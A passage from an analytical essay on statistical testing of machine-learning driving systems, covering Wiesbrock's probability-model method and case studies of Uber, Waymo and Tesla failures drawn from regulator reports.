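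A railway has far more than two classes. To keep the work manageable, engineers using Wiesbrock's method first list the things a train may encounter and divide their properties into classes, such as strong, moderate, weak or no wind. They then assign each class a probability, using weather records or railway statistics where possible, and write simple rules for how properties depend on each other, for example that faster lines have longer and straighter sections. An algorithm uses these probabilities and rules to calculate the probability of every combination of classes.

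The algorithm keeps the probability of each individual property fixed and fits the rules as closely as it can. Suppose it is cold 30% of the time and snows 10% of the time. Treating the two as independent would give snow in warm weather a 7% probability. With a rule that it snows only when it is cold, the algorithm assigns 10% to cold with snow, 20% to cold without snow and 70% to warm without snow. This keeps the totals for cold and snow the same and gives snow in warm weather zero probability.

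The program can draw test cases at random, such as a high-speed line with five sections, two road crossings and light rain. A simulator can then turn them into images. Engineers can also compare the training data with the model to see which classes the data contains too rarely.

The railway example covers weather, tracks, signals, crossing roads, stations, forests and a few vehicles. It doesn't cover the state of the train's camera, so a test drawn from it will never include a dirty lens. Many of its probabilities are placeholders. For instance, signals and crossings are equally likely anywhere along the line, and road vehicles don't slow down near a crossing. The example shows that engineers can build such a model, but not yet that the model matches a real railway.

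### How many tests are enough

With a probability model, a team can calculate when to stop testing. Wiesbrock gives a formula for the case where the permitted failure rate is p₀ and the developers expect the true rate to be about half of that. If the team accepts a 5% risk of passing a system that fails at rate p₀ and a 20% risk of rejecting one that is as good as expected, it needs about 20/p₀ tests. For a permitted failure rate of 1%, that is about 2,000 tests, and the system passes if it fails no more than 12 of them.

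The coupon arithmetic also allows a shorter test. If a system passes all 300 tests, its failure rate is probably below 1%. But a system with a true failure rate of 0.5% would pass all 300 only 22% of the time, so the test would usually reject it even though its rate is below 1%.

Safety targets require many more tests. Wiesbrock mentions a system that must detect 99.9999% of people on the track. By the same formula, checking that rate would take about 20 million tests, each with a person in the scene, and a team could run that many only in simulation.

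Some published criteria are looser than they appear. *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems* (Wiesbrock and Großmann, 2024) gives the example of a developer who claims a failure rate of 5%, give or take half a percentage point. The paper requires 9,326 tests and allows up to 513 failures, which is 5.5%. A system with a true failure rate of 5.5% would therefore pass about half the time.

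### The case against combination tests

Wiesbrock objects to the pairwise and higher-order testing described earlier because it ignores how often each combination occurs. A tester who covers combinations of animal, snout and colour picks roughly as many short-snouted dogs as long-snouted ones, whatever their proportions in Germany. Similarly, only two of the 16 tests for the car with four factors combine a clean camera with a fresh feed, although nearly every real drive does, so the share of those tests that a model passes can't be used to estimate its reliability on the road.

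Experiments by Wiesbrock and Großmann support the objection. They chose test images for an object detector by two-way, three-way and four-way combinations, but none of these tests reproduced the accuracy measured on random samples of the same size. In a second experiment, on pictures of pedestrians, the developer's figure was about 95.5%. Test sets that gave every class equal weight produced a clearly different result. Using realistic frequencies for each label brought the result closer to the developer's figure, and adding the dependencies between labels brought it closer still.

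These experiments compare each method with accuracy on the original dataset, which also supplied the test images. They show that combination tests don't reproduce an average over that dataset, but they can't show which method better reflects performance on the road, where the proportions may differ from those in the dataset. Testers who use combinations are usually trying to find failures rather than reproduce the average.

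### Why representative tests miss rare conditions

A representative test set contains rare conditions only as often as they occur. If a feed freezes on one drive in 10,000, a team would need three million representative drives to get 300 with a frozen feed. The team could produce those 300 much sooner in a simulator by deliberately delaying the frames.

Hauer and colleagues make the same argument from testing theory. To reveal failures, engineers should choose tests based on a hypothesis about what will go wrong, such as bad weather impairing a sensor, and look for extreme cases within each scenario type. Dividing the inputs into types and then picking tests at random within each type isn't reliably better than picking at random from all inputs.

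Even a scheme designed to spread tests efficiently assigns very few to rare conditions. Wiesbrock and Großmann recommend dividing the tests among classes by Neyman allocation, which in its standard form gives each class a number of tests proportional to its frequency multiplied by the standard deviation of its results. Suppose the camera feed freezes on about one drive in 10,000, and a model misses a pedestrian on 80% of those drives and on 0.2% of ordinary ones. Of 10,000 tests, the scheme would assign about nine to the frozen feed. This is the right choice for measuring the average miss rate precisely, because such a rare condition hardly affects it.

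The average can therefore look good while the system fails badly in one condition. Here is what a team might find if it deliberately tested two rare conditions alongside ordinary drives.

| Condition | Share of real drives | Tests | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean lens, fresh feed | 99.98% | 10,000 | 20 | 0.2% |
| Dirty lens | 0.01% | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Frozen feed | 0.01% | 300 | 240 | 80% |

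Pooling all the tests gives a failure rate of 3.3%, which matches neither real driving nor any single condition. Weighting each condition's rate by its share of real drives gives 0.21%, the figure a customer needs to know how often the car will fail. The two rare conditions add only about a hundredth of a percentage point to the rate for ordinary drives, so most failures will happen in ordinary conditions. But engineers need the 80% failure rate for a frozen feed, because it shows that the car has no working defence against that fault, which a check on capture times might catch easily.

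Wiesbrock's own method allows for both figures. A team can assign existing tests, including combination tests, to the classes of the probability model and weight the results accordingly. This works only if every class that occurs in the ODD has at least some tests, which combination testing is good at providing. The weighting also makes the result less certain than the same number of representative tests would, so the team has to recalculate its margin of error.

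Wiesbrock also gives an example in which an acceptable average is not enough. Suppose a train's detector misses one light-skinned person in ten billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. With equal numbers of each, it misses about one person in 100 million on average, which may be exactly what the specification allows. Wiesbrock argues that the detector must meet the limit for each group separately, and he draws a separate set of representative tests for each. A team can do the same for dirty lenses if the model has a class for them, using realistic weather and traffic but a smeared lens in every test.

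## Were the conditions behind known failures on anyone's list?

Accident reports and recall notices provide some evidence of whether developers miss conditions they could have named. A developer may never have listed the condition behind a failure, listed it without testing it, tested it in too few variants or combinations, or known about it and accepted the risk. The cases here all come from the United States, where regulators publish recall reports and some of their letters to manufacturers.

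### A pedestrian away from the crosswalk

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres ahead. At 72 km/h, the car could have stopped in less than 50 metres, even within Uber's braking limits.

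But the software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It predicted that she would either stay where she was or travel along the next lane. It identified the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had added to avoid braking for false alarms. The human operator was looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

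Fortune (2019) quoted an investigation document's finding that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the more precise final report, the software assigned no explicit goal, such as reaching the other side, to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their movement, but only while it classified them as pedestrians, and it never classified Herzberg as one. Adding a crossing goal for pedestrians would therefore not have saved her alone, but keeping her tracking history might have.

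Uber trained its operators to deal with jaywalkers, using motorised dummies to imitate them on a closed course. Operators also told the NTSB that they routinely encountered jaywalkers while the system was driving, so Uber's recordings very probably contained many. The city had also foreseen the problem and put up four signs on the central reservation telling people not to cross there. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no formal safety plan, which may explain why it trained operators to deal with jaywalkers but didn't require the software to do so.

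Uber later changed the software to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, kept each object's history when its classification changed, and removed the one-second delay. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact. It is unclear whether Uber had ever tested the old software with a person pushing a bicycle.

### School buses and a conflict between two rules

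Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus displaying its stop signals, so the condition was on a list every driver there has to know. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had designed its cars to stop for such buses and also to get out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses.

In a December 2025 recall report to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo explained how these two rules had come into conflict (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo knew of 12 resulting citations between 25 September and 14 November. By 17 November it had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles so that waiting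 for the bus takes priority.

Both rules existed before August without causing this behaviour. The update could therefore have made Waymo's earlier school bus tests out of date even if they were thorough, as in the lane-change example by Hauer and colleagues. It is not publicly known whether Waymo repeated those tests on the new release.

The update did not end the problem. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was loading children and sent a remote assistance agent a query about whether the bus had active signals. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car had flagged the right condition, but the agent's answer was wrong. NTSB was still investigating in March 2026, so it is uncertain whether the agent misread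 a clear picture or had a poor or delayed one.

In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the recorded incidents had happened after the update. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because citations undercount violations (the first known case, on 22 September 2025, didn't lead to a citation) and schools are closed for much of the summer.

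### Dark traffic lights and late answers

Remote assistance had also caused trouble three weeks before the Austin incident. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of driverless cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

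Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat them as four-way stops but sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but requests for confirmation arrived faster than staff could answer them, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited.

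Waymo hasn't published the number of requests or the length of the delays, so the figures in this example are invented. Suppose the staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive ten. If a power cut raises that to 30, the queue grows by ten a minute. After half an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one will take 15 minutes to reach the front. Repeating a test with one car at one dark signal would never reveal this delay.

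Waymo writes that its approach had worked in smaller power cuts, so it had experienced the condition, but not on this scale. It paused the service and then began giving its cars information about regional power cuts, so they can cross junctions where the traffic lights are out more decisively.

Of these failures, this one is closest to the late input described earlier. The cars detected that they had no answer yet, so they waited for one and blocked streets. A car with a frozen camera feed, however, may not detect the problem and may keep driving.

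### Closed freeways and flooded roads

In spring 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into construction zones on freeways. Other companies had already treated roadworks as a special condition, including Mercedes-Benz with Drive Pilot. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn about and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

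A scenario catalogue could file both groups of incidents under one tag, such as "construction zone", but a closure sign on a ramp looks very different from a row of cones beside the car's lane. The first set of measures evidently didn't prevent the second group of incidents. Waymo said the failures happened because some cars didn't recognise the construction zone and others gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second reason resembles the conflict of rules in the school bus case.

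The Phoenix closures may also have involved missing or stale data. They were planned, so somebody knew about them before the cars arrived, but it is unclear whether Waymo's cars had no data on them, had old data or failed to use the data they had. In June, Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better and to slow down when the car might be in one. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures beforehand.

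With floods, the weakness was instead in the car's response. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph (64 km/h) limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and continued. The British taxonomy of operating conditions had listed standing water in 2020, and the car's sensors worked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) limits the defect to faster roads, which suggests that the cars responded properly to floods on slower ones. Slowing without stopping may have been a deliberate compromise, because a car that stops in a fast lane can be hit from behind, but Waymo hasn't explained it.

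The same day, Waymo stopped its cars from operating when and where fast roads were more likely to flood. In effect, it narrowed the operational design domain (ODD), which is much quicker than changing and testing the software. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, Waymo was still working on a permanent remedy.

### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, brakes and accelerates under a driver's supervision. In mid-2021, Tesla began to phase out radar and rely only on cameras. It also added software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identifies nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the software failed to detect the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before impact.

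These conditions had been on lists for years. The British taxonomy of 2020 included airborne particles, and Ceccarelli and Secci's list of camera failures, from the same year, included lens flare. Tesla's *Limitations and Warnings*, a page of the Model 3 manual, lists fog, direct sunlight and dirty cameras. The copy dates from July 2023, four months before the fatal crash, but the page deals at least partly with cruise control. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, an undated manual page specifically about FSD, warns that low visibility can significantly degrade performance.

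Tesla therefore knew about the condition and relied on the driver to deal with it. Drivers can only do that if they realise the cameras can't see, which is why the failed warnings matter. In 2024, Tesla also changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA has asked why.

Tesla began developing an update to the detection software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal November 2023 crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage of investigation in March 2026. The investigation covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

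In July 2026, NHTSA asked Tesla for the kind of count that coverage measures require. Its *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how many examples in the training, validation and test data for two versions of the detection software show fog, glare or airborne dust. It also asks which kinds of poor visibility the system cannot recognise, and requests background on a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us". Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. Unless they become public, outsiders can't tell whether the data lacked these conditions or the software failed despite plenty of examples.

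The letter also quotes a post in which Tesla argues that FSD can handle "whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare", because the fleet drives half a million miles every three and a half minutes. Glare and fog are not rare, and Tesla's cars must have driven through both many times. But driving through fog adds nothing to the training data unless someone saves the recording and can find it again. Tesla told NHTSA that gaps in its data and labels had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes some crashes may have gone unreported as a result.

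### Which step failed

The table gives the most likely classification of each case. Most of the classifications are uncertain because companies rarely publish their test plans.

| Case | Who had named the condition | Step that probably failed | What is not publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, pedestrian away from a crosswalk | Uber's operator training, the city | Never listed as a goal in the software's path prediction | Whether Uber tested a person pushing a bicycle |
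| Waymo, stopped school buses | State law, Waymo | Tested in too few combinations | Whether Waymo repeated its tests on the August release, and why incidents continued |
| Waymo, dark traffic lights | Waymo | Tested on too small a scale | How many cars waited, and for how long |
| Waymo, freeway construction | Other carmakers | Tested in too few variants | What closure data the cars had |
| Waymo, flooded fast roads | British taxonomy | Tested in too few combinations, or known and accepted | Why the cars were designed to slow without stopping |
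| Tesla, poor visibility | British taxonomy, Tesla's manual | Known and accepted, with the driver as the safeguard | How many examples the datasets contained |

No case in the table is classified as "listed but not tested", though some may belong in that category. An outsider can find a condition in a manual or a law, but would need the company's own test records to show that nobody had tested it.

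In all six cases, somebody had named at least the basic condition before the failure. It would therefore have helped more to pass the listed conditions on to the right engineers, combine those conditions, and repeat the tests after each update than to list more single conditions.

### The problem of hindsight

Almost any condition looks foreseeable after an accident. An investigator who knows what happened can search every law, manual and taxonomy for that one condition, while the engineers had to choose beforehand which of thousands to test. Suppose a driverless car follows 30 rules, such as stopping for school buses and not blocking priority vehicles. Any two of these rules might conflict, which makes 435 possible pairs. After one pair has failed, it seems obvious that the engineers should have tested it, but nobody asks about the other 434 pairs.

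Vague entries also make lists look better than they were. "Pedestrian" covers Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle, but an engineer working from that word would probably have tested someone crossing the road without one. A fairer standard would count an entry only if it predates the failure and is specific enough to define a test that the system at the time would probably have failed.

Tesla's case meets this standard fairly well. Driving towards a stationary vehicle in fog or low sun is a simple test, and the warnings in the manual came before the fatal crash. Uber's case is nearly as strong, since its training course already had moving dummies and Uber only needed to add a bicycle to one. The San Francisco case is weaker because someone had to think about the whole fleet instead of a single car, although the smaller power cuts had given some warning.

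The school bus case shows that a condition can be foreseeable even when the way it leads to failure is not. The cause would have been very hard to predict, because engineers would have had to realise that a change in how the cars predict other road users' behaviour could make a waiting car treat itself as being in the way. But repeating ordinary school bus tests on the new software, with long waits and other traffic, could have exposed the failure without anyone predicting its cause.

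Researchers could test foreseeability more fairly by giving engineers only the documents that existed before a failure. They would then show the engineers a list that mixes the real cause with conditions that never caused trouble, and ask which to test first. If the engineers ranked the real cause no higher than the harmless conditions, its presence on a list from before the failure would be weak evidence that the failure was foreseeable.

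### Failures that never reach a report

Incident reports are also a biased sample, because a condition that engineers list, test and handle properly doesn't produce one. Suppose a company lists 200 conditions and handles 190 of them well. The other ten cause incidents, and so do five conditions that nobody listed. Someone reading the reports would see that two-thirds of the failures came from listed conditions and might conclude that listing is useless, even though 95% of the listed conditions caused no trouble. The 7,000 dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed are a rare published example of the successes that incident reports usually leave out.

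The six cases also can't show what share of all failures is foreseeable, since anyone who searches for foreseeable failures will find some. Four of the six involve Waymo, but that doesn't mean its cars are worse than others, because its large fleet was driving about two million miles a week when NHTSA opened its school bus investigation in October 2025. At that rate, a failure that happens once in 500,000 miles will happen about four times a week.

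None of the six cases involves a frozen or delayed sensor feed. Such faults may rarely cause accidents, or ordinary checks may catch most of them. They are also easy to miss in an investigation, because stale frames look normal. If a car brakes late, an investigator without the frames' capture times could reasonably conclude that the software was slow to react.
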